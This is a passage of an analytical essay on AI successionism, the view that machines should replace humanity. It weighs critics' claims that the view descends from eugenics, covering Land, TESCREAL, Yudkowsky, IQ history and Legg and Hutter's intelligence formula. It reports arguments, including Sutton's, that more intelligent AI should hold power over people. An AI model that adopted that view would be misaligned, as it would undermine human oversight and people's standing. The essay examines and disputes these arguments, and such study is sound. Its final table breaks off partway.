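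Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes Land as the sharpest thinker of accelerationism, but calls for an answer to him that "doesn't abandon our own agency". The New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school where he had taught, cut ties with him in March 2017 over his tweets about Muslims and immigrants.

Others have also talked of new species, and they may not have got the idea from Land. In *Are digital elites literally trying to establish a new species?*, Carrigan quotes a conversation that the journalist Harry Shukman recorded undercover with Simone and Malcolm Collins, an American couple who campaign for larger families. They wanted to find like-minded friends whose children could marry theirs, and said that "the only path forward is likely to be speciation". Their view is close to that of "Hyper-Racism", but the conversation does not show that they had read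 it.

Press interest in Land grew in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Tucker Carlson and a guest discussed his ideas about AI for nearly half an hour on a programme watched by millions. Early in 2026, about a hundred people came to a party for Land in a San Francisco mansion, hosted by David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney. Yarvin joined Land on stage. Many guests told a New Yorker reporter that they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporter found them admiring, "even starstruck", but their questions did not suggest particularly right-wing sympathies. She also heard that more Silicon Valley reading groups were taking up his work.

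A party and some reading groups are weak evidence of what an industry believes, but they do suggest which of Land's ideas appeal to his new readers. People at the party kept bringing up the line from "Meltdown" about nothing human getting out, which he wrote long before his racial theories. Somebody asked what the point of having children was if humanity was doomed. The musician Grimes, who has three children with Elon Musk, asked whether anyone could still direct the machines towards human ends, and said she felt "an incredible urge to make it stop". Land predicted that AI would change her mind.

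Negarestani thinks people use Land mainly for permission. Tired left-wingers get the thrill of radicalism without the work of organising, and the far right gets a sophisticated vocabulary for what it already wanted to say. Engineers may get something similar, because someone who believes machine succession is inevitable has less reason to ask whether he should help bring it about. This would make Land influential even among people who have never read "Hyper-Racism".

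## What evidence do critics give that AI succession descends from eugenics?

Nick Land quoted a biologist's eugenic programme with approval, so he knew and used eugenic ideas. Most people who welcome replacement by AI mention no eugenicist. Critics who trace their views to eugenics therefore argue in steps. They say that eugenicists developed transhumanism, transhumanists began the effort to build human-level AI, and some people in that effort now accept that machines will replace us. The evidence for the second step is good, but the evidence for the first depends heavily on one man, Julian Huxley.

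### Seven movements and an acronym

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the fullest case in "The TESCREAL bundle", a paper published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. Gebru had proposed a paper on how eugenic thinking influenced the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In a public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that they kept finding links between these people and the same overlapping movements. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, belonged to or had close ties with nearly all of them. The two writers combined the names of the seven movements into the acronym TESCREAL to save space.

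| Movement | Central idea | Prominent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should carry humans beyond their biological limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, driven by technology and free markets | Max More, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | AI will soon improve itself so fast that it leaves human understanding behind | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
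| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | The far future is among the things that matter most in deciding what to do | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord |

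DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a short summary from Gebru's research institute, claims that the ideals behind much of the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Gebru and Torres mean the ideals of the people who set the field's goals and fund it, not those of everyone who works in it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper, notes that many AI researchers have never heard of the movements in the bundle.

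### People, texts, attitudes and effects

The strongest evidence is about people. Ben Goertzel, who wrote a cosmist manifesto, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and described his aim as "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to him, later co-founded DeepMind. According to Globaia, DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel at his mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit and won an investment from him. Thiel also gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies later invested $500 million in Anthropic.

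People from these movements did a great deal to start the race for AGI. Their money has mattered less since then, because Microsoft and other large companies have invested far more, and those companies can want a profitable product without any theory about posthumans. Nobody on this list ran a sterilisation programme or belonged to a eugenics society. Gebru said she was surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics" while reading Goertzel, but she describes finding that he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans. This links AGI directly to transhumanism, and to eugenics only if transhumanism is a kind of eugenics.

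Torres argues for this link by dividing eugenics into two waves. The first tried to change whole populations over many generations by influencing who had children. The second began with genetic engineering in the 1970s, which raised the prospect of altering individuals directly. In its "liberal" form, parents and patients would choose for themselves, though Torres expects they would lose much of that freedom in practice. Torres says transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics.

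Many transhumanists reject the label of eugenics because they associate it with force. This objection is weak, because Hermann Muller's plan for artificial insemination was voluntary and he counted it as eugenics. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, which would influence heredity in much the same way. But this connects eugenics with transhumanists who want abler human beings, while successionists expect those abler humans to give way to machines too. Many transhumanists mainly want to live longer themselves, and would be horrified by the idea that a machine should replace them.

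Gebru and Torres also compare the promises of eugenicists and AGI advocates. Francis Galton wrote a utopian novel, *The Eugenic College of Kantsaywhere*, in which people had to pass tests before they could have children, and Wells described his world state as a utopia. AGI advocates promise an end to illness, poverty and sometimes death. These promises are similar, but the similarity is weak evidence of descent, because socialists, missionaries and sellers of electricity have also promised paradise.

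The evidence about attitudes is more damaging. Torres found messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the press would call the movement "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". In one, Bostrom, then a student, wrote that black people are more stupid than white people, said he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and called the email disgusting. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but when it came to whether genes contribute to differences between groups, he left the question to others with more knowledge.

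In 2002 Bostrom published a paper on existential risks, the dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In a short section on "dysgenic" pressures, he notes that in some places people of high intellectual achievement have fewer children, and says that over a very long time humanity might evolve into a less intelligent and more fertile species. Julian Huxley had expressed the same fear in 1962. Critics often leave out the rest of the section, where Bostrom plays the danger down. He writes that IQ scores had been rising, that parents would soon be able to choose genes for their children, and that natural evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it.

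The passage shows an old eugenic worry, and the second wave's answer to it, surviving in a founding text of the field, but not that Bostrom wanted AI to replace us. In *Superintelligence* he warned that advanced machines might wipe out humanity, and that they might build a dazzling civilisation with nobody conscious to enjoy it.

Some of Torres's other examples of discriminatory attitudes are weaker evidence. Torres says that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, on whom Land also drew. This is relevant because Murray writes about inherited intelligence. But Torres also mentions Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired effective altruism, because he defended infanticide for some disabled newborns. Many disabled people find Singer's argument appalling, but it is about the child's suffering and the parents' wishes, not heredity.

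Finally, critics point to the effects of AI development. Gebru and Torres say that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes persist among the people building AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They cite a *Time* report that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. They also cite a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, whose investors withdrew because they believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big companies' models performed badly in those languages. *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper on anti-Blackness in AI, takes up the argument and says that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not really include Black people.

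These harms matter whatever caused them, but they are poor evidence that AI succession descends from eugenics. Clothing firms also pay very low wages in poor countries, and investors in other industries also abandon small companies when a giant arrives. The harms also come from building AI, which a company can do without wanting to replace humanity.

### Was Julian Huxley the link?

The University of Fribourg article on Huxley calls him "the intellectual father of transhumanism". He was certainly a eugenicist who named transhumanism, but whether the present movement descends from him depends on whether its founders learned from him.

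Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, is as hostile to transhumanism as Torres is. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for it and argues that its leaders replaced open enthusiasm for new technology with talk of safety while keeping the same goals. Her argument supports Gebru and Torres's account of how the later movements connect. But she follows the usual account of how contemporary transhumanism began, which starts with Max More's Extropians in the 1980s. They were libertarians from Californian computing, often hostile to government as such, whereas Huxley was a public scientist who wanted state planning.

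Transhumanists did later claim Huxley as a forerunner. Bostrom's history of the movement, published in 2005, 17 years after the Extropy Institute was founded, credits him with the word "transhumanism" and also discusses Haldane and Bernal. But people often look for distinguished forerunners once a movement exists, so this credit doesn't show that the founders learned from Huxley. Evidence of his influence would have to come from letters, reading lists or early Extropian writings that draw on his essays. The case Gebru and Torres make in public rests on the shared word and the shared wish to transcend human limits.

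Even proof of influence would not fully establish the critics' claim. Huxley wanted the whole species to advance together and remain human. Bernal came much closer to successionism, and he is a likelier source, because Arthur C. Clarke and other writers on space travel admired his 1929 book and passed on its ideas. But Bernal, who knew eugenics well, rejected its method as inadequate and turned to machinery for that reason.

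### Digital eugenics

In 2025 Torres shifted the argument from the idea's origins to what kind of idea it is. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the aim of replacing biological humans with digital beings, by copying our minds into computers or by building separate AIs. Thiel's view falls just outside this definition. When Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time and then said yes. He wants radically transformed, immortal bodies, but told Douthat he would rather have his body than a computer program that simulates him.

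Torres argues that the older eugenicists wanted to improve humanity, whereas digital eugenicists want to supersede it, and sees the new aim as the most extreme form of the old one. Torres's articles describe the old aim somewhat differently, though. In one, traditional eugenics seeks to improve "the human species as such", and in another it seeks the dominance of certain groups, such as white people. Replacing everyone looks like the first goal taken to excess, but it is harder to see as an extension of the second, since the dominant group would vanish too.

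Torres says digital eugenicists hide their aim by using the word "extinction" ambiguously. It can mean either terminal extinction, the end of our species, or final extinction, the end of our species without successors. If an asteroid killed everyone next year, humanity would undergo both. If people gradually chose artificial successors, and these outlived the last human, humanity would undergo only terminal extinction. *Homo erectus* also underwent only terminal extinction, if it was our ancestor.

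When a futurist promises to prevent human extinction, listeners can fairly ask which kind. But terminal extinction covers very different events, including a massacre that leaves robots in charge and a slow change that every generation accepts. Torres calls anyone who tolerates either one a "pro-extinctionist", which makes them all sound equally sinister.

Torres says the wish for separate AIs to replace us has become wildly popular in Silicon Valley. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Vox that he meets many people in AI who think a future without humans would be better. He said some of them believe it is unethical to have a "bio baby" because the parents might grow attached to the biological world. Lanier knows the industry well, but he gave no names or numbers. Andrew Critch estimates that far fewer than half of AI developers would accept human extinction.

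Some of the people Torres lists as digital eugenicists fit the label badly. Torres includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because he joined the waiting list of a start-up that hopes to preserve customers' brains for uploading. Wanting a digital afterlife for himself doesn't commit Altman to the view that anyone else should go without children or give up their place on Earth.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

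Critics also accuse people who warn that AI could kill everyone of holding ideas that descend from eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes researchers in AI ethics who hold that all concern about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is rooted in eugenics. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres makes the accusation against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

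Torres argues that the title leaves out the words "in the near future". A 2024 report from the institute says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Readers of the book could easily miss this, so Torres's complaint is fair. But Torres also says that the two men want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", and the same report contradicts that, because it says humanity should wait until it can build such systems safely, however long that takes.

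The case that they would welcome our replacement rests on remarks Yudkowsky made in conversation. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that his worry was not "being replaced by a better organism" but that the organism would not be better. He told Daniel Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this is not the trade-off we face.

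Yudkowsky seems to accept succession in principle while firmly opposing it in practice. His qualification matters for policy, because he thinks the machines that companies are now building would kill us and put nothing worthwhile in our place. But anyone who would accept the sacrifice under ideal conditions holds that humanity's survival can in theory be outweighed, which is the core of experiential successionism.

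Another remark comes much closer to eugenics. Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once parents could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. He saw a case for letting existing people refuse brain enhancements, but not for extending that choice to their children. He was judging which kinds of people should be born, and ranking first disabled children and then all present-day children by the quality of their minds. He didn't propose to forbid anyone from having children. But ordinary humans would die out through a change in who is born, as the family lines of Wells's "inefficient" would have, rather than through a war with machines.

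Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as musing that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park, and takes this to mean that our species would be eliminated. But the sentence begins by supposing that people might have enough "real sentiment", and it follows a description of happy beings living in computers powered by the Sun. Yudkowsky may well have meant that people would move out and spare the Earth out of love for it, instead of using it for materials. Either way, he gave little thought to those who would want to stay.

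Yudkowsky made all these remarks. The only evidence against Soares is the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which expresses a wish to "fill the stars with fun and wonder", and the position of the institute he runs. Torres agrees with both men that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but wants a permanent ban on it, while they want a ban until it is safe.

### Critics of the critics

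Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting, free speech and equal laws. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the acronym's seven beliefs holds the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

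This is a good objection to much of Torres's writing, and it applies especially to succession. A person can donate to prevent malaria because of effective altruism and still find the replacement of humanity monstrous. But Brennan discusses whether the movements are one ideology and whether it is dangerous, and doesn't address the claim that they descend from eugenics. Two parties that share assumptions may well have got them from the same source, so the analogy doesn't settle that claim.

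James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher now at Vanderbilt University, replied in 2023 with the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They accused the critics of treating a mix of different philosophies as a single toxic ideology promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, and argued that the left needs its own futurism. They were still disputing the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

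Hughes has a stake in the matter, as a transhumanist himself. Gleiberman describes a 2002 strategy paper in which he urged his fellow transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action to make new technologies safe and share them fairly. She treats this as rebranding. It could equally show that transhumanists really did disagree about politics, and the older history supports Hughes here, since Haldane, Bernal and Muller were all on the left. Being on the left is no defence against the charge of eugenics, though. Haldane and Muller wanted to breed better humans while they were socialists, and American Progressives supported sterilisation. The accusation that Gebru and Torres are engaged in conspiracy thinking is also overdone, because they rely mainly on published manifestos, public grants and an old mailing list, and a network can be influential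 without being secret.

Another defense, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, argues that Gebru and Torres's complaints about futurists who expect a heaven on earth echo early and mid-twentieth-century theological arguments, chiefly over Christian postmillennialism, the belief that believers will build a golden age before Christ returns. The parallel may be sound, but it also suggests that a writer can easily find ancestors for almost any view by matching themes, without evidence that the later thinkers read the earlier ones.

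### Did successionists read the eugenicists?

In their published arguments, most successionists acknowledge borrowing from sources other than eugenics. Moravec drew on Cairns-Smith's theory about clay crystals. Guillaume Verdon appeals to the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organises itself to capture energy. Shiller starts from philosophers' puzzles about duties to future people, and Sutton from his own field. Land is the clear exception, because he draws on eugenics through Campbell, and he also writes the most about race.

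The fact that the others don't cite eugenicists is weak evidence that eugenics didn't influence them. Since 1945 few people have wanted to cite a eugenicist for support, so a writer who had learned from one might not mention it. Much of the record consists of interviews, posts and talks, which have no footnotes, and Larry Page's opinion is known mainly from Max Tegmark's recollection of a party. Ideas can also spread without citations. Millions of people have read *The Time Machine* or novels in its tradition, and could have absorbed from them the idea that humanity is a stage on the way to something else.

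The claim of historical descent from eugenics is strong for Land, plausible for transhumanism in general, and unproven for Moravec, Sutton, Shiller and Page. Taking the claim further would require looking at what these men read when they were young.

### Other explanations

Jan Kulveit theorizes, without reference to eugenics, that successionism comforts people who fear what they are building. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* adds that these people may grieve that machines will surpass them at everything they are good at, and that they have grown up believing that technology makes life better. They assemble the comforting idea from existing attitudes and ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the picture of AIs as our children, and the worship of strength in Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. Kulveit points out that Andreessen's manifesto adapts a passage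 by Filippo Marinetti, who wrote the *Manifesto of Futurism* and co-wrote the *Fascist Manifesto*.

Kulveit's theory explains the timing better than the critics' does. Eugenics has existed for well over a century, while people began discussing successionism at parties and symposia only when its adherents were building the machines. But Kulveit's theory is hard to refute, because almost any belief comforts someone.

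The two accounts predict different things. If successionism mainly relieves the conflict people feel over building AI, it should be most common among those closest to the work and have little to do with their views on heredity. If it mainly continues eugenics, its adherents should also tend to worry about who is having children, as Land does. Nobody has surveyed them, but Sutton and Shiller, at least, have not argued for succession on the grounds that the wrong people are having children.

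Other opponents of successionism point to the culture of San Francisco as an explanation. They describe a city where human life looks squalid, with homeless people in broken wheelchairs outside the offices, while driverless cars pass by and everything mechanical seems to work. They add that gifted mathematicians and programmers often revere a world of pure structure, beside which people seem muddled and temporary. This may explain why the idea finds listeners in California now, but not where it came from, because Bernal was working in Cambridge, Moravec in Pittsburgh and Sutton in Alberta.

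The same opponents also trace successionism to a habit of moral abstraction, which is almost the reverse of eugenics. Reformers extended rights to women, other races and, to some degree, animals by asking people to look past the kind of body someone has. Successionists ask the same for machines, as Page did when he called Elon Musk a speciesist. Eugenicists mostly wanted fewer people to count. But Wells combined abstraction with eugenics in 1901, when he refused to judge people as races and then asked which of them were efficient enough to have a future. A successionist reasons in a similar way when they refuse to favour humans and then give the world to whichever minds score highest.

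## Did AI take its idea of intelligence from the eugenicists?

Anyone who wants the most intelligent beings to inherit the world needs a way to identify them. Psychologists built the first widely used scales of human intelligence between 1905 and 1916, and American eugenicists soon used them to judge who should have children. AI researchers have borrowed from that tradition more than once, including from a statement signed by well-known defenders of the claim that races differ in intelligence. But AI's best-known formula for intelligence comes mainly from the theory of computation, and it omits heredity, race and any comparison with other people.

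### From Galton to IQ

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton tried to prove that mental ability runs in families and largely decides who succeeds. He had no test of ability, so he counted the eminent relatives of judges, statesmen, scientists and poets, and treated reputation as a sign of natural gifts. This method cannot separate talent from advantage, since a judge's son also benefits from good schooling and his father's connections. Galton also graded races, and put Africans about two grades below the English. He later tested people's reaction times, hearing and coordination.

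The French psychologist Alfred Binet thought that more complex tasks would reveal more. In 1905 he produced 30 short ones, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and repeating digits. He wanted to find schoolchildren who were so far behind that they needed special teaching. The philosopher Stephen Cave points out in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that Binet did not design the test to make fine distinctions or to rank people.

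A year earlier the English psychologist Charles Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single "general intelligence", or *g*. Later researchers have confirmed the pattern many times, and one common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The cause remains in dispute. Spearman thought *g* was a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that if every test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will share some, so scores will rise and fall together without any single power behind them.

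Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist and committed eugenicist, published an expanded American version of Binet's test in 1916. He popularised the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which the German psychologist William Stern had devised. Testers divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Terman predicted that experiments would uncover "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence", and complained of the "unusually prolific breeding" of people he thought inferior. Courts used the scores too. Carrie Buck, whom Virginia sterilised after *Buck v. Bell*, was about eighteen when a tester gave her a mental age of nine, although her school reports had been satisfactory.

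During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. In 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank "Nordic" Europeans highest, southern Europeans lower and black Americans lowest. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless. Cave thinks the analysis had already helped bring in stricter immigration laws, though historians dispute how much legislators relied on it. Binet had used a similar test to decide whom to help, but Terman and Brigham used tests to decide who should be kept from having children or entering the country. Cave says this history does not discredit the whole science of mental testing.

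### A definition from the *Wall Street Journal*

In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement by Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware. She wrote it in response to the uproar over *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray had linked intelligence to class and race. She defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. She also reported average IQ gaps between races and said there was no definitive explanation for them.

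Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign. Fifty-two did, and 48 refused. The signatories included Arthur Jensen, Richard Lynn and J. Philippe Rushton, who all argued that genes partly explain racial gaps in IQ. They also included respected specialists not known for that view, like John Carroll, who had surveyed decades of research on mental tests. Gottfredson's work had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which supporters of eugenics founded in 1937.

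In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a widely read paper on the language model GPT-4. They quoted the 1994 definition as the consensus of a group of psychologists and used it to organise their tests. Critics soon noticed where the definition came from. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023), in *Linda Gottfredson*, linked to a profile of Gottfredson by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremists. The Microsoft researchers then removed the quotation and the citation. Their revised text describes an informal definition focused on reasoning, planning and learning from experience, all of which are on Gottfredson's list.

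The borrowing was careless, since only two in five of the people Gottfredson approached had endorsed the "consensus". But it is weak evidence that eugenics shaped the research, because the list contains nothing about heredity or race, and a psychologist who detested Rushton could have written it.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published the field's best-known definition 16 years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They collected ten other definitions, including Binet's, and looked for what these had in common, rather than basing theirs on Gottfredson's. They quoted the statement of the 52 only afterwards, to show that it did not conflict with their own definition. They also quoted Terman's definition of intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but dismissed it as "not really much of a definition" because it leaves abstract thinking undefined.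 One of the ten definitions does have a link to the eugenicists, since its author, Walter Bingham, had sat with Terman on the committee that devised the army tests.

A newer definition depends much more on psychologists' theories. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten areas and adapts human tests to each, following a theory named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and Carroll. Cattell was a eugenicist who warned in the 1930s that British intelligence was declining because less able people had more children. But Horn rejected the idea of a single general factor of intelligence. Psychologists accept the theory because it fits test results, which they can check without sharing Cattell's politics.

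### The formula

Legg and Hutter's informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything it deals with, such as a game or a puzzle, that sends back observations and rewards. They turned this into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
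- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference" computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
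- Σ means that one multiplies reward by weight for each environment and adds up the results.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to do better on average if it expects simple patterns.

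Suppose there were only two environments. One is chess. In the other, the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of its last move. The figures below are invented, because nobody can calculate K exactly. They compare Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a simple program that remembers its last two moves and learns which ones earn rewards.

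| | Alternating game | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 bits | 10 bits | |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | |
| Deep Blue's expected reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Simple learner's expected reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |

The simple learner scores 128 times higher than Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter wanted a result like this because Deep Blue could only play chess. But the learner wins here only because the alternating game has a shorter description than chess. On a reference computer with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 3 bits and the alternating game 10, and Deep Blue would score 0.1125 and the learner 0.0009.

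Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference computer could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that although almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

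### One scale, without the bell curve

Like IQ, universal intelligence gives everyone and everything one number. Of any two agents, then, either one is more intelligent or they tie, even if each is better at different things. Legg and Hutter counted the single scale as an advantage, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that reducing general intelligence to one quantity requires arbitrary choices. The reversal in the chess example illustrates this.

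The formula ignores heredity because it counts only what an agent achieves, not how it got the ability. It doesn't sort agents into groups, so race plays no part in it. It also doesn't rely on human norms. Modern testers set the average IQ at 100 by definition, so a score shows only how a person compares with other people. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. At the top they put AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. They speculated that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, whereas Terman expected his own kind to come out on top.

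Krakauer observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence "largely without reference" to the psychology of testing. He treated 19 AI models like people taking five standard tests, and found that one common factor explained 90 per cent of the variation in their scores, far more than in humans. Part of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything, and when he allowed for release dates the figure fell to 77 per cent. Companies also train their models on much the same text, which would make the scores rise together. The factor seems to be weakening as firms build models that specialise in reasoning, but Krakauer had data on only four recent models.

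So AI researchers could have arrived at something like *g* from their own results. DAIR's claim that the drive for AGI is rooted in eugenics is about the ideals of the people who pursue it, and the formula gives that claim little support.

### Intelligence as a title to rule

Cave traces how people have used the idea of intelligence to justify ruling others. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings. Aristotle went further and argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature, that men should rule women, and that humans should rule animals, all for the good of the ruled. For most of the next two thousand years, Cave says, Europeans valued piety more than intelligence and justified power by God's will or by inheritance. Aristotle's argument became useful again from the seventeenth century. Republicans who wanted to replace hereditary rulers could appeal to talent, and colonisers could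 say that the peoples they conquered were unfit to govern themselves.

Cave thinks that AI researchers have inherited an exaggerated respect for intelligence. He quotes a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and two other scientists, who wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Eighteenth-century writers would have credited hard work and thrift, and even Galton thought that ability needed zeal. Cave also suggests that people who equate intelligence with dominance are more likely to fear superintelligence. That may be so, but if an intelligent machine is one that achieves its goals, people whose goals conflict with the machine's have reason to worry whether or not anybody thinks it is entitled to dominate.

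Rua Williams, who teaches computing at Purdue University, makes a related criticism on behalf of disabled people in *Disabling Intelligences* (2025). Taylor Quinn's admiring essay about the book (2026) quotes Williams's central comparison, that eugenicists separated worthy from unworthy life and "the project of AI is producing a separation between worthy and unworthy minds". Williams also describes a "Disability Diversion", in which developers justify a product by saying it will help disabled people, without having asked them what they need. Some of the book's other examples, such as lenders' software that discriminates against black mortgage applicants, have more to do with profit and biased records than with ranking minds.

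Williams's idea of "metaeugenics" comes closer to successionism. It means eugenic standards that people apply to themselves, until "you can fervently believe in the rightness of your own destruction". This describes fairly well someone who thinks humans should give way to machines because machines will think better. But the idea could also be used to dismiss any sincere opinion as a symptom, so successionists' reasons still need an answer.

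The claim that intelligence fits on one scale is separate from the claim that higher scorers have a better right to live or to rule. Aristotle had no intelligence test, yet he held that reason gives a right to rule, and a teacher who follows Binet can use a scale to give the lowest scorers the most help. Even Gottfredson conceded in her statement that research on intelligence cannot dictate social policy, because it cannot determine our goals.

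Successionists do not need a single scale of intelligence. If machines become better than us at everything, they will score higher however anyone combines the tests. If they are better only at some things, people have reason to accept a single score's ranking only if they accept its weights.

They do need some claim about what a machine is entitled to if it is better. Sutton predicts that the most intelligent things will gain power. That may be nearly true by definition if intelligence means achieving goals, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to power. He also asks why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it is smarter, which is an objection only if being smarter gives a right to rule. Control successionists who argue this way rely on that idea, which Cave traces to Aristotle, and so does Land when he ranks people by IQ.

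Experiential successionists don't need AI's idea of intelligence. Shiller's case depends on how good the machines' lives would be, not on how intelligent they are. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't help him, because they treat consciousness as relevant only where it affects performance.

Anyone who says that AI should govern because it is more intelligent has to explain why clever people should not already govern everyone else, starting with people who have intellectual disabilities. They might reply that only an enormous gap in intelligence justifies such authority, like the gap between a parent and a toddler. But parents have authority over a toddler for the child's own good, and they are supposed to give it up as the child grows up.

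## Where does the comparison with eugenics fail?

Supporters of AI succession can point to at least four differences from eugenics. Succession would not favour some humans over others. Machines might really be superior, whereas the supposedly superior races were not. Nobody would have to use force. Succession would also rely on engineering rather than breeding. How much each difference matters depends on the kind of succession. Of the five cases below, only compulsory sterilisation has happened, and the others are forecasts, proposals or fears.

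| Case | Who is replaced | Who decides | Means | Measure of worth | What happens to the living |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's New Republic (1901) | People judged inefficient, whom Wells mostly pictured as not white | A ruling class of capable, scientific people | Contraception, costly parenthood, land laws, some executions | Efficiency | Most live on without children, and the rulers kill a minority |
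| Compulsory sterilisation (from 1907) | People classed as feeble-minded, insane or hereditarily ill | Officials, doctors and judges | Surgery | Supposed quality of heredity | They live on, unable to have children |
| Land's separating elite (2014) | Everyone outside the elite | Nobody in particular, since couples choose partners and the rich buy technology | Marriage within a class, then genetic engineering | IQ and success in the market | They live on as a lower species |
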